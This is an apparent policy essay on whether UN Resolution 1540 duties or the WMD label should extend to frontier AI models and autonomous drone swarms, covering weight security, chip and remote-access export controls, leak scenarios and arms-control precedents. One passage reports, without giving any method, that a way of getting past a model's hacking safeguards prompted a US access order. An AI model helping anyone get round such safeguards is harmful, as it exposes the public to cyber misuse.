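Resolution 1540 is about non-State actors, so level 3 looks like the natural minimum. Level 4 would be wiser for Heron, because a state's hackers could steal the file and someone could then leak or sell it, as Khan passed on Pakistan's centrifuge designs. According to the RAND study, level 5 would need help from national security agencies and was not yet achievable, so a duty to reach it would have been impossible to fulfil.

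Limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights, as Anthropic began to do in 2025, is one useful measure. A thief could copy Heron in 2 hours and 13 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, but would need about 93 days at one megabit per second. Ordinary customers would barely notice the limit, because text answers are tiny compared with the weights. It does not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, which is one reason the duty must also require locks and guards.

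### Chips and data centres

The chips that train and run models are the closest thing in AI to uranium. Each has a serial number, few companies can make the best ones, and an inventory check would reveal a theft. Heron's 100,000 chips would be very hard to hide because they would need well over 100 megawatts of electricity. States already know how to guard such a site with fences, background checks and records of who enters.

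In its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, chose to control chips and weights for similar reasons. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that training the most advanced models requires large clusters of chips, and that other developers can copy a model's architecture much more easily than they can train a new set of weights. BIS wanted the weights of the best American models to leave the country only under strict security conditions.

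American chip controls already include some of what an accounting duty would require. To get a licence to send Nvidia's H200 chips to China, an exporter must describe how the buyer checks its customers and list intended remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that a company headquartered in China also needs a licence for advanced chips, even if it installs them in another country.

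But a serial number helps only if someone checks where the chip is. In 2025, BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress that year, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. No international body counts AI chips the way the International Atomic Energy Agency counts nuclear material, and a resolution modelled on 1540 would not create one, because 1540 leaves inspection to each state.

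The larger weakness is that running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Training Heron took 100,000 chips, but running one copy takes 16, which fit in two ordinary servers. Chip controls can therefore make it very hard for a private group to train its own Heron, but they do much less to stop the group from running a stolen copy. Uranium is different because a thief cannot make a bomb from one part in 6,000 of the finished material.

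### Downloads and remote access

An encrypted download of weights looks like any other traffic, so border controls on AI have to work at the sender's end, before the data moves. A foreign user can also query a model hosted in another country without ever receiving its weights. The law has to treat transferring weights and providing remote access as separate transactions.

The January 2025 rule required a licence to export the most advanced closed weights to any buyer in any country. The Trump administration never enforced it, so nobody knows how well the licences would have worked. BIS nevertheless kept the entry for weights on the control list until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

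The order to Anthropic went much further, because it restricted access to models whose weights never left the company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Public reports say the department acted because of a method for getting past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

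Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and both models were available again from 1 July. The episode is strong evidence that a government can quickly withdraw a hosted model worldwide, which it could not do with a published one.

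The order was a poor model for a duty based on Resolution 1540, which covers people acting without lawful authority, whatever their nationality. A nationality test blocks a hospital in Canada but allows access to an American who wants to make a virus. Checking each customer's identity and purpose would fit the duty better, though it would take much longer to set up than a ban. Heron's developer could give most customers a version that refuses questions about dangerous viruses and reserve the full version for laboratories it has vetted.

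It is also doubtful whether remote access counts as an export under existing American law. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable sees its answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department could reply that users can train a rival model on enough of those answers, a process known as distillation. The article finds this unconvincing because people can also reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the program itself, yet the rules do not treat sharing the program with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A resolution meant to cover remote access would need to name it explicitly.

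BIS's November 2026 rule regulates remote use by controlling chip exports. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips that they know will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them meet the threshold.

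Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts linked data centres together if they share work as a single system, so a provider cannot avoid the rule by dividing 2,000 chips among several networked buildings. Here American export law already adds up small units, as supporters of the WMD label want the law to do for drones.

The BIS rule's threshold is far too high to stop someone from running a stolen model. If one copy of Heron needs 16 H100s, a data centre could host 47 copies for Chinese companies without reaching it. The rule would not cover a terrorist group with a front company in Europe. BIS designed it to slow down large Chinese developers. A duty about non-State actors would need a lower threshold and checks on every customer who rents even a few dozen powerful chips.

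None of these controls covers weights that are already public. The Wassenaar controls exempt software in the public domain, and the American rule of January 2025 exempted published models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks if they apply at the right chokepoints. For a model like Heron, those chokepoints are the chips before training and the weights before publication.

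### Reports, and help for states without experts

For AI, a state's report to the 1540 Committee could list the licensing authority, the large data centres, the licensed developers and the minimum security required for model weights. Nicolini suggests software audits and model cards, which are short documents describing a model's abilities and limits. These would give the Committee more concrete information than an "X" showing that a law exists.

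Some of the most useful information should stay out of public reports. A detailed account of how Heron helps make a virus would help someone who wants to make one, and a description of the developer's defences would help a thief. The Committee would need a confidential channel for this information, but its fifteen member governments might not trust one another to keep it secret.

Periodic reports are also too slow for responding to a theft, since a thief can copy Heron in an afternoon. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs a separate database to which states voluntarily report lost and stolen nuclear material. A similar database for model weights would let cloud companies in other countries look for the stolen file. Reports would need to be due within hours or days, since OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the breach of its Medicare portal.

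Resolution 1540 invites better-resourced states to help those that lack legal expertise or equipment. The shortage of expertise is worse for AI, because few governments employ people who can test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. A small country does not need its own testers if it can rely on those of UK AISI or a similar institute. It would more often need help with drafting a licensing law, recognising restricted chips at customs and responding when someone rents local servers to run a stolen model. The Committee's expert group, which already had vacancies in March 2026, would need more people to take on AI.

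### When a copy leaks

Suppose that Heron's developer has a licence and reaches security level 3, and that a state's hackers steal an administrator's password. They copy the weights over a fast connection that nobody had restricted. A year later one of them sells the file to a private group, which eventually posts it online. States lose control over Heron in several steps:

| Stage | What a state can still do | What it can no longer do |
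|---|---|---|
| Training | Refuse the licence or the chips | |
| Access through the developer's servers | Restrict users or switch the model off | |
| Theft | Search for the copy, if the developer notices | Rely on the developer's safeguards |
| Private sale | Prosecute the seller and buyers, and check who rents chips | Know who has the model |
| Public download | Make it harder to run many copies | Recall the model |
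| Smaller versions | Control pathogens, laboratory equipment and other targets of misuse | Rely on chip controls |

The most important loss of control happens when a model is stolen, and the accounting duty would not reveal the theft. Before the theft, one company can change or withdraw the model, but afterwards a state would have to find every copy, which is practically impossible once the model has been released publicly.

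Restricting access to chips still gives some control over a leaked model. Running one copy takes 16 chips, which cost about $1,000 to $1,500 a day at the rental prices mentioned earlier, so almost any organised group could afford it. A thousand copies would need 16,000 chips, and a cloud company would notice such an order. Chip controls are therefore more useful against large-scale cyber attacks than against biological ones, for which one copy may be enough.

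This advantage also fades. Users can often store each weight with half as many digits and lose little quality, which would shrink Heron to 500 gigabytes and let it run on eight chips. Someone could then use its answers to train a much smaller model that specialises in viruses. At that point the best remaining controls would be the ones Resolution 1540 already requires on the pathogens and equipment themselves.

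### Drone parts

The same duties work better for drones, because somebody has to make and move every unit. A group that wants 4,000 small drones that choose their own victims needs 4,000 airframes, cameras, batteries and explosive charges, and 16,000 motors if each drone has four. A state can license the sale of complete armed drones and forbid private groups to have them. Owners can find a missing crate by checking their stock against their records, and they can lock and guard their warehouses.

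Drone parts are harder to control because farmers, photographers and hobbyists buy the same motors and cameras. Licensing every sale would be unworkable, so a better rule would require sellers to report unusually large or suspicious orders, as EU law does for some chemicals that can be made into explosives. Export licences have limited effect when the ordinary market is so large. China, the main producer of small-drone parts, has required export licences for some of them since 2023, yet Ukraine and Russia have both obtained enough parts to build millions of drones.

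Explosives are a more promising point of control, because most countries already license them and few hobbyists need any. How much licensing helps depends on the size of the charge. Arming 4,000 drones with 1.5-kilogram charges takes six tonnes of explosive, which is very hard to buy or make unnoticed. With the three-gram charges in Russell's example, it takes only 12 kilograms.

The targeting software has the same weakness as Heron's weights. Once someone leaks a program that finds and follows people, a state cannot count or recall the copies, and the program can run on a cheap chip inside the drone.

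## What an extension would damage

Even if the Security Council could write workable duties for armed drone swarms and AI models like Heron, calling these systems weapons of mass destruction would do some damage, which the Council could avoid by leaving out the name. The duties themselves would also do damage, whatever the systems were called.

### A wider category

Governments condemn the use of even one nerve-gas shell, but say little when an army fires a thousand ordinary shells in a day. This distinction is clear, which probably helps to deter armies from using gas. Putting explosive drones in the same category as nerve gas would make it less clear. Ukraine makes about 10 million drones a year and depends on them to hold its front. If it began using large autonomous swarms, its allies would have to condemn it for using WMD or accept that such weapons are sometimes justified, and a government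 that wanted to use gas could cite their acceptance to defend its own decision.

A low threshold for drone swarms would make the WMD category harder to justify. *In Defense of 'WMD'* (Kallenborn, 2020) suggests a rough baseline of 1,000 drones, each carrying as much explosive as an M67 hand grenade. Together they would carry about 184 kilograms, less than half of what a standard American 2,000-pound bomb contains. The drones could kill far more people, because each could target a different person, but it would still be hard to explain why the swarm is a WMD and the bomb is not. Kallenborn admits that the number is fairly arbitrary and wants better modelling.

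Including general-purpose AI models would stretch the category even further. The term WMD refers to weapons that almost nobody is allowed to use, and it would mean little when applied to a product that office workers use every day.

The risk that a broader WMD label would weaken the taboo on existing weapons looks real but modest. The taboo on poison gas is older than the term, since states banned the use of gas in 1925. Congress classed ordinary bombs as WMD in American criminal law in 1994, and there is no sign that this has made sarin more acceptable. The risk would be larger for a Council decision than for a domestic statute, because governments would have to apply the label to one another's armies.

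### Whether to keep the term at all

Some scholars would abandon the term "weapons of mass destruction". As Kallenborn summarises their case, it groups together weapons that work differently, do very different amounts of damage and need different countermeasures. It is also an emotive phrase that politicians can use to win support for a war. These critics would rather use a plain list, such as "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons" (CBRN).

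Kallenborn agrees that the list is more precise and often uses it himself. But he points out that it would also put one criminal's acid attack under the same heading as a bomb that can destroy a city. He also doubts that a new acronym would be harder to exploit, because most people would hear it in the same frightening contexts as the old term.

His main argument builds on his objection that a list gives no basis for adding new weapons. He thinks only the idea of mass destruction makes people ask what the listed weapons have in common. This is a good reason for researchers to keep the term, but a weaker one for the Security Council to apply it to drones, because a government can work out which controls a swarm needs without deciding whether it resembles anthrax.

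Kallenborn also credits the WMD framework with unusual success. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have joined the three WMD treaties, while the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. But the label probably doesn't explain the difference, because the great powers wanted to keep their mines and had much less use for biological weapons. Armies also want to keep armed drones, so calling these weapons WMD is unlikely to make armies give them up.

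### Fentanyl as a test case

On 15 December 2025 President Trump designated illicitly made fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and its main precursor chemicals as weapons of mass destruction. This extended the US label to a drug that kills many people, but one at a time. The White House's *DESIGNATING FENTANYL AS A WEAPON OF MASS DESTRUCTION* (2025) gives two milligrams as a lethal dose, which works out to 500,000 lethal doses per kilogram. It also cites hundreds of thousands of overdose deaths.

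This reasoning, like Russell's argument about drones, relies on the total of many separate deaths. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution told PolitiFact that the designation was plausible because the number of deaths was staggering, even though they happen "user by user". The political scientist Brendan Green replied that the designation was "not even close to reasonable" given how people have used the term.

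Drone swarms are a better candidate for the WMD category than fentanyl, because someone who launches explosive drones at a crowd wants to kill people, while a drug dealer wants customers to survive. If a high death toll were enough without an attack, the category would also include cigarettes.

The weapon of mass destruction label for fentanyl was also largely unnecessary. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion, fentanyl is already a chemical weapon if someone holds it to poison people. A 2019 report from the US National Defense University, quoted by The Public's Radio, found no evident basis, need or net benefit for an official designation.

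The order directs the Department of Homeland Security to use intelligence on WMD proliferation against fentanyl smugglers. Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* doubts that officials will treat dealing like a plot to set off a radiological weapon, because such plots are very rare and fentanyl dealing is widespread. It also warns that governments might weaken the controls on real nuclear, chemical and biological weapons if they labelled other synthetic drugs the same way. A year is too short to test that prediction, but drones would create much the same problem of volume, because specialists who now look for a handful of dangerous shipments would have to deal with an ordinary consumer product.

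### Orbit and the ocean floor

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars its parties from putting nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" in orbit or on the Moon. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 has a similar rule for the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. Neither treaty defines weapons of mass destruction (WMD), and neither prohibits conventional weapons in orbit or on the ocean floor. Kallenborn concludes that both treaties would apply to drone swarms if swarms are WMD. He thinks armies could find swarms useful in these places because machines need no air, food or water.

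In orbit, the label would matter for fleets of small armed satellites. Golden Dome, the missile defence plan that the United States announced in 2025, includes orbiting interceptors, which would need a lot of autonomy because a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes. Russia and China could cite a Council decision on autonomous swarms to argue that the interceptors were illegal, even though weapons that can hit only missiles would not meet any test of mass killing. This gives the United States a reason unrelated to terrorism to oppose the label.

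The US Navy's MK-60 mine, which Kallenborn cites as an example of limited autonomy, was anchored to the seabed and released a torpedo when it detected a submarine. The Seabed Treaty permitted this because the torpedo was conventional. A field of such mines that shared data and chose targets together would be closer to a fully autonomous swarm. It might still count as a conventional weapon under Kallenborn's moral test, because he thinks warships are easier to tell from civilian ships than soldiers are from farmers.

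The treaty might not cover underwater drones that can move away under their own power. The United States has read it as allowing submarines to rest on the seabed because they are ships, and would presumably read it the same way for drones.

Kallenborn's conclusion also does not follow automatically. A Security Council decision would not by itself change what the parties to these treaties meant by WMD, although governments could cite it as evidence of that meaning. The Council can avoid most of the problem by limiting its definition to the resolution that contains it, as it did in Resolution 1540.

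If the parties accepted the wider meaning, some might leave. A state can withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice and from the Seabed Treaty with three months' notice. Kallenborn argues that governments should accept limits on swarms, because abandoning the treaties could lead to nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed. But a government that sees no need for nuclear weapons there may well want drones there, so the wider meaning would give it a new reason to leave.

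### The label and the use of force

Just before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, President George W. Bush told Iraqi soldiers to let foreign troops enter and "eliminate weapons of mass destruction". The United States accused Iraq of hiding chemical and biological weapons but did not say that it had a nuclear bomb. Critics of the term argue that using the same name for all three kinds of weapon made people fear the ones Iraq supposedly had as much as nuclear ones. After the invasion, American inspectors found old remnants but no stockpiles.

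Critics are probably right that the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" helped build public support for the Iraq War, but nobody can say how much. American officials also claimed that Iraq was trying to build a nuclear bomb, so the public had a separate reason to think about nuclear weapons.

Kallenborn answers the critics with a *Washington Post* poll from 2012, during the Syrian civil war. Only 17% of Americans wanted the United States to get involved militarily, but 63% would support it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its own people, and 70% if it lost control of them. Kallenborn argues that people were not simply confusing chemical weapons with nuclear ones, because the question named chemical weapons.

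This is a fair reply about Syria, but the poll measured what people thought of poison gas, which they had feared for a century. It does not show that a new label would produce the same reaction to drones carrying small explosives. Answers to hypothetical questions can also be a poor guide to what people want later. After the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in August 2013, about six in ten Americans in a poll by the *Post* and ABC News opposed missile strikes.

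The 70% figure is the most worrying one for AI. A government that let someone steal a model like Heron would have lost control of it, and if the model were legally a WMD, other governments might see grounds to intervene. Bombing a data centre would not destroy copies already stored elsewhere. A government accused of keeping such a model would find it almost impossible to prove that it had not. Iraq struggled to show that it had destroyed its chemical weapons, and model weights are easier to hide because they fit on a pocket-sized disk.

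Fear of intervention can also do some good. Kallenborn includes threats of force among the tools that governments use against WMD. In September 2013, while the United States was threatening strikes, Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. It then gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but not everything it had. President Trump ordered strikes in 2017 and 2018 after further chemical attacks.

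The fentanyl order has revived these worries. Brian Finucane of the International Crisis Group told Common Dreams that Trump was "replaying the Bush administration's greatest hits as farce". Axios' *Trump designates fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction* (2025) reports that the order followed a series of operations against alleged drug boats near Venezuela, so it did not start the military campaign. The raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, came after the order, but Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the administration justified it partly by his alleged role in a drug cartel.

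So the label was one justification among several, and the government was prepared to use force without it. This makes the label less dangerous than the critics fear, but the name alone still creates some risk. A duty to license drones or guard model weights would not lead anyone to think that a violation deserves an invasion.

### Rules for everyone except states

Resolution 1540 restricts people who act without a state's authority, while separate treaties restrain governments. Almost all states have given up the chemical and biological weapons that the resolution requires them to keep from private groups. The arrangement is less fair for nuclear weapons, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty still obliges its parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Military AI has no comparable treaty. If the Security Council copied the resolution for military AI without one, a government could jail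 someone for owning 100 autonomous armed drones while keeping 100,000 of its own.

That would leave out some of the most dangerous users. The soldiers who hunted civilians around Kherson were acting for a state, and a government planning a genocide would not need a licence. It would also lose one of the military benefits Kallenborn expects from arms control, which depends on the limit applying to armies. He argues that a treaty against swarms of more than 1,000 drones would help defenders plan, because an enemy might still build a swarm of 999 but defenders would be less likely to face 10,000.

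States have shown little interest in such limits. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. Their votes suggest that they dislike having the UN demand this of them, not that they want machines to launch missiles. The three Western powers had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

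It seems right to me for ordinary criminal law to deny armed drones to private citizens while allowing armies to have them. Most weapons laws already make this distinction, and few people think it unfair that armies may own tanks and private citizens may not. Keeping swarms away from terrorists would save lives even if no army gave up its drones. But the Council differs from an ordinary legislature because its permanent members include some of the largest makers of drones and AI models, and they would be imposing rules on everyone else while exempting their own forces.

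The duties would cause this damage even without the WMD label. The label might even reduce it slightly, because a government would find it awkward to keep buying something it had called a weapon of mass destruction. A parallel agreement that restrains states would be the more direct remedy.

### Researchers, farmers and poorer countries

Rules for AI models would burden many more civilians than rules for armed drones, since farmers and photographers don't need drones that carry explosives. Suppose 100 million people use a model and 100 of them want help making a virus for an attack. A filter that stopped 90 of them but wrongly flagged one honest user in a thousand would block about 100,000 honest users, or more than 1,100 for each would-be attacker it stopped. Those users would include students, doctors and vaccine researchers.

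That may still be worth it, because most of those users would lose only a few answers, while one successful attacker could kill thousands of people. The users would lose much more if the rules blocked them from the whole model.

A ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models would do more damage. With published weights, a hospital can run a model on its own computers and keep patients' records there, and a university can study how the model works inside or adapt it to a language that large companies neglect. Researchers also need access to the weights to find the flaws that make models dangerous. A narrow capability test would exempt most open models, but the ban would cover more of the best ones as models improved.

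Poorer countries would then depend on foreign companies for access, which those companies or their governments could withdraw. The American order of June 2026 cut off everyone's access to two of Anthropic's models within hours. The WMD treaties offer such countries benefits in return for accepting controls. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the chemical and biological conventions promise cooperation in the peaceful uses of chemistry and biology. An AI resolution without a similar promise would look like an attempt by rich countries to protect their lead.

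Russia has appealed to this resentment. In late November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on civilian AI. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said its supporters wanted a digital future without the "diktat" of certain countries and corporations, according to the newspaper Kommersant. But poorer countries also have a reason to want controls, because a new virus would probably kill more people where hospitals are weak.

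These harms come from the duties, but the WMD label would make some of them worse. The fentanyl order does not specify all the precursor chemicals it covers, and Brookings warns that companies will not know when the US government might accuse them of aiding WMD terrorism. It also fears that drug users will be too frightened to call an ambulance for an overdose. An AI developer that discovered its model could help make a virus might be similarly afraid to report it. If reporting the problem meant admitting that it possessed a WMD, the company would have a strong reason not to look for it.

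### Two vetoes

In 2025 the United States and Russia, which can each veto a Council resolution, both opposed even a modest General Assembly resolution on military AI. It proposed little more than informal talks in Geneva. The tallies for 2025 come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and those for 2026 from EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026):

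| Subject | For | Against | Abstained | United States and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Both against |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Both against |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Both against |
| Civilian AI, committee vote, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 | Russia drafted it; the United States objected |

The United States had voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024 (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). Its 2025 *Explanation of vote* said that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It welcomed discussion of military AI only outside the UN. It stayed away from the Geneva talks in June 2026 (Klare, 2026). It also objected strongly to the UN's scientific panel on civilian AI, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes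 to 2 (Associated Press, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

Russia is willing to have the UN discuss civilian AI, and its draft left out military uses. But both countries resisted new rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that their opposition helped weaken the agreement, which did not settle whether future measures would be binding.

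A resolution on non-State actors might do better than these votes suggest. The United States objected to UN control over its "warfighters", but rules modelled on Resolution 1540, which the United States itself proposed, would not apply to them. The exemption for states makes such a resolution unfair, but it also gives it a chance of passing. Even so, rules for Heron would put an AI company under UN control, which the American statement explicitly rejects.

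Even a failed attempt to extend the framework could do damage. The 1540 Committee already struggles to agree, and if some members insisted on adding AI, the dispute could delay its work on nuclear materials and pathogens. A separate resolution on AI would reduce this risk.

### What a new resolution would gain

The main attraction of a Security Council resolution is speed. Diplomats in Geneva worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade, and it took another four years to enter into force. Resolution 1540 was adopted about seven months after President Bush's speech and bound every UN member at once. A similar resolution would oblige every state to criminalize assembling or financing an autonomous swarm for an attack, so police could act before the launch and no country would remain a legal haven.

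For armed drones, this gain looks larger than the damage if the Council leaves out the WMD label. Most countries already forbid private groups from owning bombs, but their laws may not cover targeting software or buying thousands of unarmed drones for an attack. Closing these gaps would do little harm to legitimate users.

Extending the frameworks to AI models would bring a smaller gain, since existing rules already cover most hacking and deliberate help with biological weapons. New duties would mainly add security and licensing rules for model weights. Even a fast resolution might come too late. The Security Council gave states six months to send their first reports under Resolution 1540, and open models have recently taken four to seven months to catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks.

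Universal rules also matter less while most leading developers are in the United States and China. Those two governments could secure the most dangerous model weights through their own laws or an agreement with each other, without the other 191 UN members. Other countries would matter more if the weights were stolen, because someone might run the copy on a few rented servers anywhere.

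## How cheap and numerous weapons are regulated without the label

Guns are cheap and numerous, and each one kills few people. In *We the Peoples*, his 2000 report for the Millennium Summit, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan wrote that small arms could be called weapons of mass destruction because of the carnage they cause. He noted that in most years they killed far more people than the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, yet no global system limited their spread. Governments did not adopt the label, but over the next thirteen years they wrote rules for marking, tracing and exporting guns.

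### The death toll from guns

The usual estimate at the time, which was probably too high, was about 500,000 deaths a year, some 300,000 of them in wars. Mohsen Naghavi and colleagues estimated in *JAMA* in 2018 that guns had killed 251,000 people outside wars in 2016. Nearly two-thirds of these deaths were homicides and about a quarter were suicides. The Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, put the world's stock of firearms at just over a billion in 2017. That is about one death a year for every 4,000 guns. If a gun lasts 50 years, there is one death for every 80 guns over their lifetimes, close to the rate of one Russian soldier killed for every 74 Ukrainian drones.

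Annan's total came from millions of separate owners, hardly any of whom killed many people. Russell counts only the drones that one attacker launches, which makes his argument a better case for the WMD label. Police might save more than a thousand people by stopping one owner of 4,000 autonomous drones, compared with a few by stopping one gunman.

### The clause that failed in 2001

In July 2001 UN members agreed by consensus on a Programme of Action against the illicit trade in small arms. The programme, which is not legally binding, asks governments to keep records, license exports, guard their stockpiles, destroy surplus weapons and require manufacturers to mark every gun.

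African governments also wanted states to stop supplying guns to non-State actors. The United States refused, and John Bolton, who presented its position, argued that such a rule would prevent anyone from helping an oppressed group defend itself against a genocidal government. The African states dropped the demand to save the rest of the text. Camilo Reyes of Colombia, who presided over the conference, said publicly that the concerns of a single state had kept the provision out.

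Bolton's argument had some force, since governments have committed most genocides. It also protected the common practice of arming friendly rebels. But no government was asking for the right to give nerve gas to its allies abroad, and three years later the United States itself proposed Resolution 1540, which forbids all support for non-State actors seeking WMD.

Armed drones are more like guns in this respect. Iran has supplied them to the Houthis in Yemen, and other governments may want to remain free to arm such groups with them. A Council resolution that barred non-State actors from having autonomous drones would therefore face an objection that Resolution 1540 did not, even if nobody called the drones WMD.

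### From tracing to the Arms Trade Treaty

A second agreement, the International Tracing Instrument of 2005, sets standards for the marks and asks states to answer one another's requests to trace a gun. It isn't legally binding either.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 covers exports of small arms along with tanks, combat aircraft, missiles and other major weapons. A government that has joined must refuse an export if it knows that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases it must weigh the risk of serious abuses. The treaty does not explicitly ban supplying non-State actors, which India gave as one of its reasons for abstaining from the vote to adopt it.

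Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty first tried to adopt it by consensus, but Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013. The supporters then took the same text to the General Assembly, which approved it within days by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

The evidence on results is mixed at best. Tracing can show where a weapon came from. In 2017 Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, reported on more than 40,000 items recovered from Islamic State. One was an anti-tank weapon that a factory in the European Union had made and sold to the United States. It went to an armed group in Syria and was in Islamic State's hands in Iraq within two months of leaving the factory. Markings on the weapon let investigators reconstruct this chain but did not prevent the transfers. The rule proposed but not adopted in 2001 would have covered the supply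 to the Syrian group.

There is little evidence that the UN's rules have reduced deaths. Naghavi and colleagues found that the global rate of gun homicides barely changed between 1990 and 2016. But that period is a poor test of the Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect only in December 2014. Domestic gun laws, policing and organised crime also probably affect that rate more than any of the UN's rules.

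The treaty also lacks two of the largest arms exporters. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Russia never signed. The two countries accounted for about half of the world's exports of major arms between 2020 and 2024. The United States now also opposes the non-binding work. On 29 October 2026, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, it cast the only vote against a resolution on the illicit trade in small arms, and 178 states voted in favour, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site.

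None of these small-arms rules would apply to an exploding quadcopter, because it flies into its victim instead of launching a projectile. The Tracing Instrument defines small arms and light weapons as portable weapons that use an explosive to launch a bullet or other projectile.

### Resolution 2370 and its weaker verbs

The Security Council dealt with drones more directly in Resolution 2370, which it adopted unanimously in August 2017. Islamic State had spent much of the previous year dropping grenades on Iraqi troops from quadcopters sold in ordinary shops. The resolution condemns the flow of weapons to such groups, including small arms, unmanned aircraft and their components, and the components of homemade bombs. These are almost everything an attacker would need to build a drone fleet.

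Resolution 2370 imposes much weaker duties than Resolution 1540. Its strongest sentence repeats the requirement in Resolution 1373 of 2001 that states eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists. That obligation is binding and applies to drones as well as guns. But Resolution 2370 mostly "urges" or "calls upon" states to take practical steps, while Resolution 1540 requires them to adopt criminal laws and controls.

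Resolution 2370 also covers fewer people than Resolution 1540 because it concerns terrorists. The UN has never agreed on a general definition of terrorism, so a group that one government considers terrorist may be another government's ally. Resolution 1540 avoids this dispute by covering anyone who acts without a state's lawful authority.

Measures against listed terrorist groups do not cover either side in Sudan's war, though both use drones. The army is a state force, and its opponent, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, is not on the Security Council's list of terrorist groups. *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026) cites a UN figure that drones have caused 80% of civilian deaths there this year.

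In December 2023, the Council's counter-terrorism committee added guiding principles on terrorists' use of drones, which are also non-binding. Armed groups in Colombia, Mali and Myanmar have all used armed drones in recent years. The resolution has clearly not kept these weapons rare, though nobody can tell how many more groups would have used them without it.

### Two tiers for autonomous weapons

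The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, is a framework to which states add a protocol for each type of weapon. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people and is often cited as a ban adopted before the weapon was used in battle. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than a decade.

Most supporters of a new protocol favour a two-tier approach. The first tier would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully or acceptably. The second would allow the rest under conditions, such as limits on the type of target and on the area and length of an operation, and a requirement that a person be able to intervene. A ship's automatic gun for shooting down incoming missiles would belong in the second tier.

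Supporters of new rules on autonomous weapons disagree about which ones to ban. The ICRC would ban those whose behaviour the user cannot predict and those that target people. The second ban would cover even one of the small quadcopters in Russell's argument, so nobody would have to decide how many make a mass attack. The ban on chemical weapons also applies to any quantity, but the ICRC's ban would not need the WMD label.

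In September 2026, an expert group agreed on a list of elements for a future text. Its definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the usual one, but it excludes weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack has chosen the specific target and the time. This would probably exempt a Shahed that flies to coordinates entered by its crew, however many Russia launched at once, and a drone whose pilot marks a target before software takes over.

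Under the elements, states should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit the scale and duration of operations, and, where feasible, make sure the weapons can be deactivated. The elements also state that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, but they contain no agreed prohibitions. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the ICRC complained that the group had mostly restated general principles and had left out a ban on unpredictable weapons despite broad support for it.

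### The Seventh Review Conference

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, so the convention's 128 parties had to agree on a new one at their review conference in Geneva, which began on 16 November. Four versions of that mandate can be compared:

| Version | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
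| Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador and a committee chair | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

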